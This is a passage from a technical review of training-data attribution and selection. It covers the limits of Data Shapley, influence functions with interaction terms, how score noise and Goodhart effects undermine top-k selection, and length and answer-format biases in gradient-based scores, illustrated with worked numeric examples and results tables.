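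Wang, Yang and colleagues show in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this advantage is unreliable. Three clients, numbered 1 to 3, offer training data. The developer measures accuracy on a validation set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C, and a model does well on a source only if it has trained on data from that source. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source. In the second, client 3 has only data from C, while clients 1 and 2 each have data from both A and B.

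| Clients used | Accuracy in the first world | Accuracy in the second world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In the first world, every client adds 1/3 whenever it joins, so every Shapley value is 1/3. In the second, client 3 also always adds 1/3. Client 1 adds 2/3 if it joins before client 2, which happens in three of the six possible orders, and nothing otherwise. Its Shapley value is therefore (3 × 2/3)/6 = 1/3, and the same holds for client 2.

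The developer sees three scores of 1/3 in both worlds. If the developer can select only two clients, any pair will do in the first world. In the second, clients 1 and 2 together give an accuracy of 2/3, while either of them with client 3 gives an accuracy of 1. The scores contain no error, but they don't distinguish the good pairs from the bad one.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a general result by treating selection as a hypothesis test. Let the utility function $v(S)$ be the performance of a model trained on the set $S$. Someone who knows only the vector of Shapley values $\phi(v)$ must decide between two sets. The null hypothesis is $v(S_1)\ge v(S_2)$, and the alternative is $v(S_1)<v(S_2)$. A test $h$ takes the scores and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its quality is its worst-case rate of correct answers on each side:

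$$\text{TrueNeg}(h)=\inf_{v:\,v(S_1)\ge v(S_2)}\big[1-h(\phi(v))\big],\qquad \text{TruePos}(h)=\inf_{v:\,v(S_1)<v(S_2)}h(\phi(v))$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 on each side, for a total of 1. The theorem is that no test based on Shapley values can exceed that total if the utility function can be anything.

The proof depends on how much information is lost in computing the scores. A utility function for $n$ examples assigns a number to each of the $2^n-1$ non-empty subsets, and the Shapley calculation reduces these to $n$ scores. For 20 examples, it reduces 1,048,575 numbers to 20. Many utility functions therefore have the same scores, and any two of these differ by a function whose Shapley values are all zero. One such function is worth 1 for any set containing exactly one of clients 1 and 2, and 0 for any other set. Client 1 adds 1 if client 2 is absent and subtracts 1 if client 2 is present,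 which averages to zero. Adding one third of this function to the accuracies in the first world gives exactly those in the second.

Wang and colleagues prove that for any scores and any two different sets (neither empty nor the whole pool), one can construct two utility functions that both produce those scores, one favouring the first set and the other favouring the second. A test based only on the scores cannot distinguish these cases. If it picks the second set with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ when the second set is better and $1-p$ when the first is, so its worst-case accuracies in the two cases cannot sum to more than 1. The result also covers exact leave-one-out scores and the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight.

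### When ranking by score is enough

The theorem covers every utility function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce. Shapley selection is optimal for many realistic utility functions. Wang and colleagues prove this for a pool that mixes clean and bad data, such as correctly and incorrectly labelled examples, if replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance. Each clean example then scores at least as high as each bad one. The bad examples in any set of the right size can also be swapped for clean ones, one by one, without lowering performance, until only clean ones remain.

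That proof requires the budget to equal the number of clean examples. A second condition covers every budget. It requires that

$$v(S)=f\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Big)$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is increasing. Performance can level off as the total grows, but the order of the examples must stay the same whatever else is in the set. The second world breaks this condition. Client 2 is worth more than client 3 alone, but less once client 1 has joined.

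Wang and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They trained logistic regression models on pools of 200 examples. With clean data, sets chosen by Shapley value did at best slightly better than the average random set, and much worse than the best random set they found. When they flipped many of the labels, Shapley selection came close to the best random set or beat it. The poor results on clean data are stronger evidence because they measured performance on the same validation data they used to compute the scores, which should have favoured Shapley selection.

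Between these extremes, the loss depends on how quickly returns diminish. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, consider utility functions for which more data never hurts and each example adds less as the set grows. They define a number $c$ that is 0 if every example adds as much to the rest of the pool as it does on its own, and 1 if some example adds nothing to the rest of the pool. The top-k set is then worth at least $(1-c)^2$ times as much as the best set of the same size. With $c=0.2$ the guarantee is 64%, and with $c=0.5$ it is 25%. A single fully redundant example reduces the guarantee to zero, so the bound is of little use for a large pool of web text.

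These results support using scores to remove bad data much more strongly than using them to pick a small set from mostly good data. A developer who keeps the top 5% of an instruction-tuning pool usually discards many good examples, so the choice depends on which good examples work well together.

### Scoring each validation example separately

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept the criticism of top-k selection but keep the Shapley values. They note that validation accuracy is an average over many examples, so a single score hides which validation examples each training example helps the model get right. Their method, NASH, therefore computes a separate Shapley value $\phi_i(v)$ for the effect of training example $i$ on whether the model gets validation example $v$ right. This takes almost no extra computation, because measuring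 accuracy already involves checking each answer.

Adding these values up would only bring back the original scores. NASH instead looks for the set $M$ that maximises

$$\sum_{v}-\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how quickly returns diminish. The exponential makes further help on a validation example worth less once the set already covers it well. Tian and colleagues build the set greedily, adding whichever training example raises the total most.

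This solves the three-client problem. Suppose the validation set has one example from each source. In the second world, clients 1 and 2 each score 1/2 on the examples from A and B and 0 on the one from C, and client 3 scores 1 on the example from C. With $\lambda=1$, the objective is about −1.74 for clients 1 and 2 and −1.58 for clients 1 and 3, so NASH correctly picks clients 1 and 3. In the first world, it correctly rates all three pairs equally.

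The formula is based on the idea that a model probably gets a validation example right once the summed Shapley values for that example pass some threshold. Tian and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that each training example either never harms or never helps a given prediction. In one of their datasets, no training example broke the assumption in more than 0.16% of the cases sampled. This is weaker support than it seems, because adding one example to a training set usually leaves a prediction unchanged. Since the thresholds are unknown, the formula uses the exponential in place of the probability that a sum has passed its threshold.

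The main experiments trained logistic regression on pools of 200 examples and fine-tuned the language models BERT and Llama-2-7B on pools of roughly 2,500 to 8,500. In all six, NASH gave higher accuracy than random selection and top-k Shapley selection at every budget. It still did better than Shapley selection when the researchers flipped some of the labels. Replacing the exponential with a plain sum gave the worst results of the four formulas they tried, which supports their diagnosis. However, the reported accuracy is validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to maximise, so part of the advantage may not carry over to new data.

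The greedy step takes 53 seconds to choose 10,000 examples out of 20,000, but computing the Shapley values is an obstacle to using NASH on larger pools. For the language models, Tian and colleagues had to estimate these values with a substitute for fine-tuning that needs less computation. NASH still selected poorly with values that depend mainly on what an example adds to an almost complete pool. Leave-one-out, which influence functions approximate, is the extreme case of such values.

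### Adding interactions to influence functions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct influence functions directly. Let $d_i$ be the estimated shift in the parameters from adding example $i$, and $d_S$ the sum of these shifts over a set $S$. The standard estimate multiplies $d_S$ by the gradient of the query loss $f$, as if that loss were a straight line. Heo and colleagues add the next term of the expansion, which uses the Hessian $H_f$ of the query loss:

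$$\Delta f(S)\approx \nabla f\cdot d_S+\tfrac12\, d_S^\top H_f\, d_S$$

The new term contains a product $d_i^\top H_f\, d_j$ for every pair of examples. If the product is positive, the two examples have largely the same effect, so the second helps less than its score predicts. If it is negative, they help more together than separately.

For example, a model might have two parameters, both at 0, and a query loss of $\frac12(\theta_1-3)^2+\frac12(\theta_2-2)^2$. Two copies of one example would each shift the parameters by (2, 0), and a different example would shift them by (0, 1). The loss gradient is (−3, −2), so the standard estimates are −6 for each copy and −2 for the other example, and top-k selection with k = 2 takes both copies, with a predicted loss change of −12. But adding both copies moves the first parameter to 4, past its best value of 3, and lowers the loss by only 4. One copy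 plus the other example lowers it by 5.5. The corrected formula gives both of these reductions exactly.

For classifiers, the pairwise term means that two similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label and complementary if they have different labels, because inputs with different labels together help locate the boundary between the classes. For example, a second photograph of a husky adds little to the first, but a photograph of a wolf that looks like the husky adds a lot.

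Heo and colleagues tested the estimate by removing groups of similar examples, usually 400 at a time, and retraining small models from scratch. In all six settings, the estimate had a higher rank correlation with the true effects than standard influence functions did, by up to 0.67. Groups of similar examples are the hardest case for an additive score, so the improvement would probably be smaller for random groups.

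They then used the formula to select data greedily for Llama-3.1-8B, taking 5% of the pool Xia and colleagues had used for LESS. The table gives test scores for four of the seven target tasks and the average over all seven.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Standard influence, top-k | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
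| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| Influence with interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the interaction term, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence that assuming additivity does harm at this scale. Adding the term raised the average by 9.5 points and turned a method that was worse than random selection into one that beat it on every task. Half of the gain comes from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The greedy step added about 50 seconds per target to a calculation that took 31 GPU-hours.

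The correction covers only the interaction that comes from the curvature of the query loss, and still assumes that the examples' parameter shifts add up. In Hu and colleagues' regression examples, the target is a linear function of the parameters, so $H_f$ is zero and the new term vanishes. Amplification and cancellation arise there because removing one point changes the shift that removing another would cause. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues tries to model that change. When Heo and colleagues added its term to their own estimate, the correlation with retraining either barely changed or dropped substantially.

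## Random error in the scores and the effect of selecting the top

The failures in the previous section arise even when every score is exact. Real scores also contain estimator error, the gap between a score and the true effect of changing the data. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring documents therefore tends to keep those with large positive errors. To isolate this effect, suppose that the value of a set is the sum of its documents' values. The best set of k documents is then the k most valuable ones, and the only difficulty is that the developer sees scores instead of values.

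### How much of a high score is error

Suppose a document's score is $S=V+E$, where $V$ is its true value and $E$ is random error. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 3, the score has a variance of 4, a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the true value.

What is a document with score $s$ worth on average? Split the error into three independent normal parts, each with a variance of 1. The score is now the sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution, and the true value is one of the four. Someone who knows only the sum has no reason to credit one part more than another, so each has an expected value of a quarter of the total:

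$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s=\frac{s}{4}$$

Documents that score 4 are worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so about one in eight of them is worth less than the average document in the pool.

The top 5% of a normal distribution has a mean 2.06 standard deviations above the centre. For these scores, that gives a mean score of about 4.1 and a mean true value of about 1.0. If the developer keeps the top half instead, the mean score is about 1.6 and the mean true value about 0.4. In both cases the developer gets a quarter of the benefit that the scores indicate. With perfect scores, the top 5% would have had a mean true value of 2.06, so the noise halves the possible gain.

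This is disappointing but not harmful. The mean true value of the selected documents is always a quarter of their mean score, so it keeps rising as selection gets stricter, to 1.3 for the top 1%. A weaker guarantee holds for independent errors with any distribution, which is that the selected documents cannot be worse on average than random ones. A valuable document needs less luck than a poor one to clear a given threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected.

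The model assumes all scores are equally noisy. If they are not, the noisiest scores are overrepresented at the top of the ranking. Suppose the error variance is 1 for some documents and 7 for others. A score of 3 in the first group implies an expected true value of 1.5, while a score of 6 in the second implies only 0.75, yet top-k selection ranks the 6 higher. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) addresses this by ranking examples by the strength of the gradient signal relative to its uncertainty. In tests on two sets of 52,000 instructions, this was the most robust of the gradient-based scores compared.

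### When stricter selection backfires

The table compares the independent normal case with two others. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is still independent with a variance of 3, but it follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. About one document in 500 has an error above 8, compared with one in 500,000 under the normal distribution. In the last case, the errors are normal again, but 1% of the documents damage training and also score well, with an average value of −2 and an average score of 6. They might be pages that copy the wording of exam questions and give wrong answers.

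| Share of pool kept | Mean true value, normal error | Mean true value, heavy-tailed error | Mean true value, 1% harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 | −0.51 |
| 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 | −1.09 |

With heavy-tailed error, the benefit of selection peaks somewhere between the top 10% and the top 5%, then shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter. It never falls below zero, the value of a random choice, because the error is still independent of the documents' value. When the pool includes the harmful documents, the benefit does fall below zero, and these documents make up almost two thirds of the top 1%. The correlation between score and value across the whole pool is still 0.41, so a developer who checked the scores on a random sample of documents would probably notice nothing wrong.

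Both are cases of Goodhart's law, which comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Several recent papers have proved theorems about the law for a measure that equals a goal plus an error, as in the model above.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when error is independent of true value, the effect of stricter selection depends on the tails of the two distributions. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the expected true value without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value eventually returns to the pool's average. An earlier post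 by the same researchers, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explains the intuition. Under normal distributions, an extreme score most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. Under heavy tails, it most likely comes from one enormous component, nearly always the one with the heavier tail. One reader objected that ending up no better than average is hardly a catastrophe. That is fair for data selection, but the developer would still have scored the pool and discarded most of it for no benefit.

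In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) instead examine whether the measure still correlates with the goal among the selected items. With normal errors, the correlation falls to zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter. With a bounded goal and an error that follows a power law, it turns negative at the top, so the better items among those selected tend to have lower scores. They derive a rule of thumb for how strict selection can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 across the pool, the rule allows keeping no less than about half, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule was derived for small errors and is too strict for noisy scores. It would rule out any selection at a correlation of 0.5, yet keeping a tenth of the pool works well in the heavy-tailed column above.

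Dependence between error and value is harder to analyse, and probably matters more. Not every bias does damage. An error that is the same for every item leaves the ranking unchanged, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case. If the value has variance $a$, the error variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the expected value of an item grows in proportion to its score with slope

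$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}$$

With $a=1$, $b=3$ and $c=0$, the slope is one quarter, as before. It is negative only if $c$ is below −1, which means that each extra unit of value lowers the error by more than a unit. The score would then fall as value rises throughout the pool, and even a small test would reveal this. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that the value varies more than the error. They call the result benign because the value of the selected items keeps rising even as the correlation among them fades.

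When the distributions are not normal, dependence between error and value can do much more harm without being visible in most of the data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value, but has its heaviest tail where the value is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the selected items falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur with low values, and selection drives the value towards its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

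Light-tailed error therefore doesn't guarantee that stricter selection will keep raising the mean true value if the error depends on that value. Kwa and colleagues give a case in which true value is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 for documents with values between −1 and 1 and zero for all others, so the most valuable documents have exact scores. A score of 6 still almost always belongs to an ordinary document with a large positive error, because true values of 6 are much rarer than errors of that size. As selection becomes stricter, the mean value of the selected documents levels off at 1. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but strict selection favours the upper end of the range from −1 to 1.) If every document had the larger error, the mean would grow without limit, so making the best documents' scores more accurate removes most of the benefit of strict selection.

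The available measurements come from reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. Yet earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers the true quality of the responses. Kwa and colleagues think this happens despite light-tailed errors because error and quality are not independent. Attribution scores may behave differently, but a developer could check by plotting the tail of their scores. A light tail would reduce the concern about the heavy-tailed column of the table but would not affect the last column.

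Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to hurt, so developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle. This is less of a problem in data selection, because a developer can train small models at several budgets and see where the results start to get worse. This works only if the results come from fresh data, which a later section discusses.

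### Random seeds and data order

Randomness in training produces error close to the independent noise of the simple model. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models and different scores. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of outcomes over such runs depends on the data. An example can affect that distribution in ways the average doesn't show. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs.

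Their results also bear on the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found between influence estimates and the effects of retraining from scratch. In single runs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues likewise found almost no relation between the predicted and actual effects of leaving out one example, but the two agreed closely when averaged over many seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They made these predictions by differentiating through the training run, so the result doesn't show that influence functions would do equally well.

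Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, without the 5,000 images whose removal they predicted would lower the validation loss most. Choosing the images with predictions from a single seed improved accuracy over training on everything, and averaging the predictions over ten seeds improved it more. The simple model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of averaging. If seeds accounted for two of the three units of error variance, averaging ten runs would cut the total to 1.2 and raise the mean true value of the top 5% from 1.0 to 1.4. More seeds would add little, because the remaining unit is the same in every run.

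A developer could also fix the seed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of attribution while a model acquires a skill, does this for its retraining checks, which resume from a saved state and keep the data in the same order. The output then depends only on the data weights, so the checks measure the same quantity that the scores predict. Fixing the seed is less useful for a newly selected dataset, because a developer who discards 95% of the pool cannot keep the original order. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that even a tiny change in the size of the training set can shift when each example appears and lead a run with the same seed to a quite different solution.

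### Approximating the curvature

Influence functions require the inverse Hessian, which is far too large to compute for a language model. Engstrom and colleagues note in their paper on metagradients that efficient approximations usually lose accuracy, and that the approach has no guarantee of correctness outside strongly convex problems. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) aims to improve the approximation, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the Hessian.

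This error is not independent across documents or runs. Practitioners add a damping constant to the Hessian. If the constant is 0.1, it changes the inverse from 0.1 to 0.099 in a direction with a curvature of 10, but from 100 to about 9 in a direction with a curvature of 0.01. Every document that acts mainly along the flatter direction loses about nine tenths of its score in every run, so averaging over seeds does not help. If the model learns something rare and useful from those documents, the error is correlated with their value, and the reassuring results for independent error no longer apply.

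### Overfitting the query set

The developer usually wants a model that does well on a whole kind of task, and the query set is a small sample of it. Suppose a document's effect varies from one problem to another with a standard deviation of 3. Its average effect on 25 problems then has a standard error of 0.6. If all the documents in the pool are equally good and these errors are normally distributed, the top 5% will still appear better than average by 2.06 × 0.6, or about 1.2 per document, by chance alone.

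Retraining would not expose this mistake if the developer measured the result on the same 25 problems. The selected documents do help with those problems, perhaps because they share a topic or a format with several of them. The errors are also correlated across documents. If the query set happens to contain four problems about train timetables, every document about timetables rises in the ranking and the selected set favours them, so adding more documents of the same kind does not average the error out.

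The risk grows with the number of choices that the developer fits to the query set. It was high when metagradient selection used a few dozen instruction queries to fit a count for every example in the pool. It was much lower in the image experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, because most of the target tasks had thousands of query examples and several had tens of thousands. They still computed the loss on a fresh random fraction of the query examples each time, so that no fixed set would influence every round, and kept separate examples for checking the result.

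Another approach is to clean up the query signal before scoring. *Beyond Similarity* (2025) criticises the usual averaging of query gradients. It applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the gradients vary most, and keeps the first half of the components to represent what the task requires. This can remove the quirks of individual problems, but not a quirk that many query examples share, since that would look like part of the task.

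### When the highest-scoring data do worst

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Best, Differently*, tested the effect of selecting more strictly from a large pretraining corpus. They used quality scores, not attribution scores. A language model rated documents from 0 to 5 on 11 properties, such as coherence, factual accuracy and educational value, and smaller models learnt to reproduce ratings of this kind across the corpus. The researchers then made selections ranging from the top-scoring 100 billion tokens to the top-scoring 900 billion, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each. The model trained on only the highest-scoring text did worse than those trained on the same amount of text drawn from a wider range.

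The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. The averages are recomputed from the individual benchmark scores because three of the averages printed in the paper do not match those scores.

| Selection of 100 billion tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.2% |
| Highest combined quality scores | 60.0% |
| Random sample from the top 700 billion by combined quality score | 62.3% |
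| Best by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is | 62.7% |
| Random sample from the top 700 billion by perplexity | 63.9% |
| ODiS | 66.3% |

If the documents' values add up, independent error never makes selection worse than random, so it cannot by itself explain why the text with the highest quality scores did worse than random text. Either high scores went with something harmful, or the values did not add up. He and colleagues argue that the values did not add up. The top-scoring texts were unusually similar to one another, so the model saw less variety. Their remedy, ODiS, combines the 11 correlated ratings into four uncorrelated ones and takes the best documents on each. ODiS gave the best average result, which fits their explanation, but it also changes what counts as a good document, so the gain may not come from diversity alone.

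In Heo and colleagues' experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, top-k selection by attribution scores (standard influence) also did worse than random selection. It did better than random when the method allowed for interactions between examples, which suggests that the failure came more from redundancy among the selected examples than from noise in the individual scores.

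## Length, wording and scale: what scores reward besides usefulness

Averaging over several runs reduces random errors, but not errors that favour the same kinds of example every time. An example may score high because its answer is short, because its answer has the same format as those in the query set, because it matches a target whose scores are all high, or because its label is wrong. Researchers have proposed a cause and a correction for most of these biases. The evidence of harm is uneven, since some studies trained models on the selected data and others only inspected it.

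### Short answers

In instruction tuning, the loss on an example is usually the average loss over the tokens of its answer. The example's gradient is therefore the average of the token gradients, and averaging cancels much of what they do not have in common, so the gradient's norm (its length as a vector) tends to shrink as the answer gets longer.

Xia and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which each token's gradient is the sum of a part common to the whole answer and independent noise. If the common part has a norm of 1 and the noise has an average squared norm of 24, the gradient of an answer with $n$ tokens has a norm of about $\sqrt{1+24/n}$, which is 5 for one token and 1.1 for a hundred. They doubt that the noise is independent, because the tokens of a text are related, but the norms in their data did fall with length. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*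 (2025) reports the same pattern throughout the fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which ranks examples by how much they would damage a model's safety, gives a second cause. A model that has mostly seen long responses gives a low probability to the token that ends a response early. That token's high loss greatly affects an average over three tokens but barely affects an average over three hundred.

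The dot product of two gradients is the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query gradient has a norm of 1. A short candidate with a norm of 5 and a cosine of 0.4 scores 2.0, while a long candidate with a norm of 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. The short candidate ranks higher, although its gradient points much less in the direction that helps. If the developer divides each gradient by its norm, only the cosines remain, and the long candidate ranks higher, with 0.9 against 0.4.

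In Xia and colleagues' model, noise spreads the scores of short answers more widely, even though their dot products are no higher on average. Short answers are therefore overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, and top-k selection picks the ones whose scores the noise happened to raise.

Xia and colleagues measured the effect by selecting 5% of their pool with each version of the score and training Llama-2-7B on each selection. Randomly selected answers averaged 105 tokens.

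| Target | Test score, random | Test score, dot product | Test score, cosine | Answer length, dot product | Answer length, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11 tokens | 15 tokens |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 20 tokens | 44 tokens |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19 tokens | 101 tokens |

With the dot product, selection no longer helped, and the average score of 45.7 was slightly below that of random data. With the cosine, the length of the selected answers depended much more on the target. Answers were short for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, and long for BBH, where the query examples contain worked reasoning.

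Xia and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model trained only on short answers doesn't learn to write long ones, and they don't consider it a failure of the influence formula. They suggest that selecting individual tokens would be a better remedy, but it required too much computation. *LearnAlign* (2025) reports similar harm in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Plain gradient matching selected problems with much shorter responses, and the model trained on them did worse than one trained on problems selected by a method that replaces the gradient norm with a measure of how often the model succeeds.

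Normalised scores can still favour short texts. Suppose a text's token gradients all have a norm of 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and one of them points in the same direction as the query gradient. The cosine for a text of $n$ tokens is then $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.5 for 4 tokens and 0.1 for 100. If the developer averages the token gradients, the dot product is $1/n$, so normalising reduces the 4-token text's advantage from 25:1 to 5:1. If the developer sums them instead, the dot product is 1 for both texts, so normalising creates the 5:1 advantage.

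This may explain a result in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia and used normalised influence functions to find the sentences behind facts it had learnt. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences for each fact, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Only 19% mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. Sindlinger and colleagues blame normalisation for the fragments, because it gives more weight to a single mention in a very short text. They studied only attribution, so it is unclear how much a model would lose by training on such fragments.

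*TRIM* (2025) also found that LESS, which already uses the cosine, chose shorter examples for GSM8K than a method that scores individual tokens. This too only compares selections, so it doesn't establish which length is right.

### Targets with higher scores

A developer who wants a model to improve at several tasks has to compare scores across them. LESS ranks each candidate by its highest similarity to any subtask, which works only if a given score means the same for every subtask.

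*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven targets: two coding tests, two mathematics tests, BBH, MMLU and IFEval, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions. The pool was UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, coding and logic problems, and each target had the same number of query examples. Scores were much higher on average for MMLU than for BBH, even though the pool contains less material resembling MMLU. When LESS selected 10% of the pool, the selected examples scored highest on MMLU more often than on any other target.

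Dai and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on the selections. The table includes their own method, BIDS.

| Share of pool | Selection | MMLU | BBH | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Random | 64.9 | 64.8 | 18.1 | 43.4 |
| 5% | LESS | 65.1 | 62.7 | 19.7 | 43.9 |
| 5% | BIDS | 64.9 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 44.6 |
| 10% | Random | 64.9 | 65.0 | 17.8 | 44.9 |
| 10% | LESS | 64.7 | 62.0 | 19.3 | 44.4 |
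| 10% | BIDS | 64.9 | 65.1 | 23.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | Random | 65.1 | 65.2 | 18.8 | 45.7 |
| 15% | LESS | 64.6 | 63.2 | 21.2 | 45.2 |
| 15% | BIDS | 64.6 | 63.7 | 22.6 | 46.1 |

LESS did worse than random selection on MMLU at two of the three budgets, by 0.2 and 0.5 points. These deficits are too small to support Dai and colleagues' conclusion that over-selecting for a task can harm performance on it. All six selection methods in their main comparison gave MMLU scores between 64.5 and 65.1, so the choice of data hardly affected MMLU, and the examples LESS chose for it were probably wasted rather than harmful. The loss of 2 to 3 points on BBH is more serious. The pattern also depends on the model, since LESS had a higher average than random selection at every budget with Mistral-7B.

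BIDS makes two changes. It starts from a table of scores with a row for each candidate $i$ and a column for each query example $j$. The first change puts the columns on a common scale by subtracting each column's mean $\mu_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$A_{ij}^{\text{norm}}=\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Suppose the scores for a general-knowledge query have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.001, and those for a coding query have a mean and standard deviation of 0.002 each. An ordinary candidate scores 0.010 on the first query and 0.002 on the second, while an excellent coding example scores 0.008 on both. If the developer ranks candidates by their highest raw score, the ordinary candidate comes first, with 0.010 against 0.008. Normalising each query's scores gives the ordinary candidate 0 on both and the coding example −2 and +3, so the coding example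 then comes first.

The second change is to choose examples one at a time. With $T$ for the set chosen so far, BIDS adds the candidate that has the largest value of

$$\max_j\Big(A_{ij}^{\text{norm}}-\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k\in T}A_{kj}^{\text{norm}}\Big)$$

At each step, BIDS picks the candidate whose score on any one query example most exceeds the average of those already selected. Take three candidates with normalised scores of (3, 0), (2.8, 0) and (0, 2). BIDS picks the first, which makes the average (3, 0). The second candidate then improves neither column, while the third improves the second column by 2, so BIDS picks the third. A rule that used only each candidate's highest score would have picked the first two.

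BIDS had the highest average of the six methods at every budget. Without its two changes, selecting by the highest score on any single query example gave averages of 44.2, 45.0 and 45.0 at the three budgets. Normalising raised these to 44.3, 45.6 and 45.7, and choosing one example at a time raised them to the values in the table. But much of the advantage over random selection comes from IFEval, so the name "balanced" slightly overstates how evenly BIDS improves results. At the 15% budget, the average over the other six tests was slightly lower with BIDS than with random data.

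Dai and colleagues suspect that the length of the query answers also contributes to the differences in scale. Across six of the seven tasks, shorter answers went with higher average scores (correlation −0.77), and MMLU had the shortest answers. The seventh task, IFEval, did not fit the pattern, and there was no clear relation within tasks. The scores were cosines, so gradient norms cannot be the reason. Dai and colleagues suggest that averaging over tokens may bias a gradient's direction as well as its norm, but six tasks are too few to settle this. The favoured task also depends on how the scores are combined. When the rule used single query examples instead of task averages, normalising raised MMLU's share of the selection.

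### Answer format and wording

A match in gradient direction may reflect the format of an answer more than the skill behind it. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks, including trivia, arithmetic and code, in seven answer formats, which fell into three classes: true-or-false judgements, a choice of four options, and structured text. They compared the average gradient directions, corrected for noise in individual examples. The cosine was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same format, but about 0 between versions of the same benchmark in formats from different classes. Trivia questions with lettered options were closer to arithmetic problems with lettered options than to the same trivia questions in true-or-false form. The result held across eight models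 and from early pretraining to the finished chatbot.

Kim and colleagues also examined the training sets that Xia and colleagues had released and found that the target benchmark's own format was over-represented in the selections for MMLU, BBH and TydiQA. Examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the TydiQA selection.

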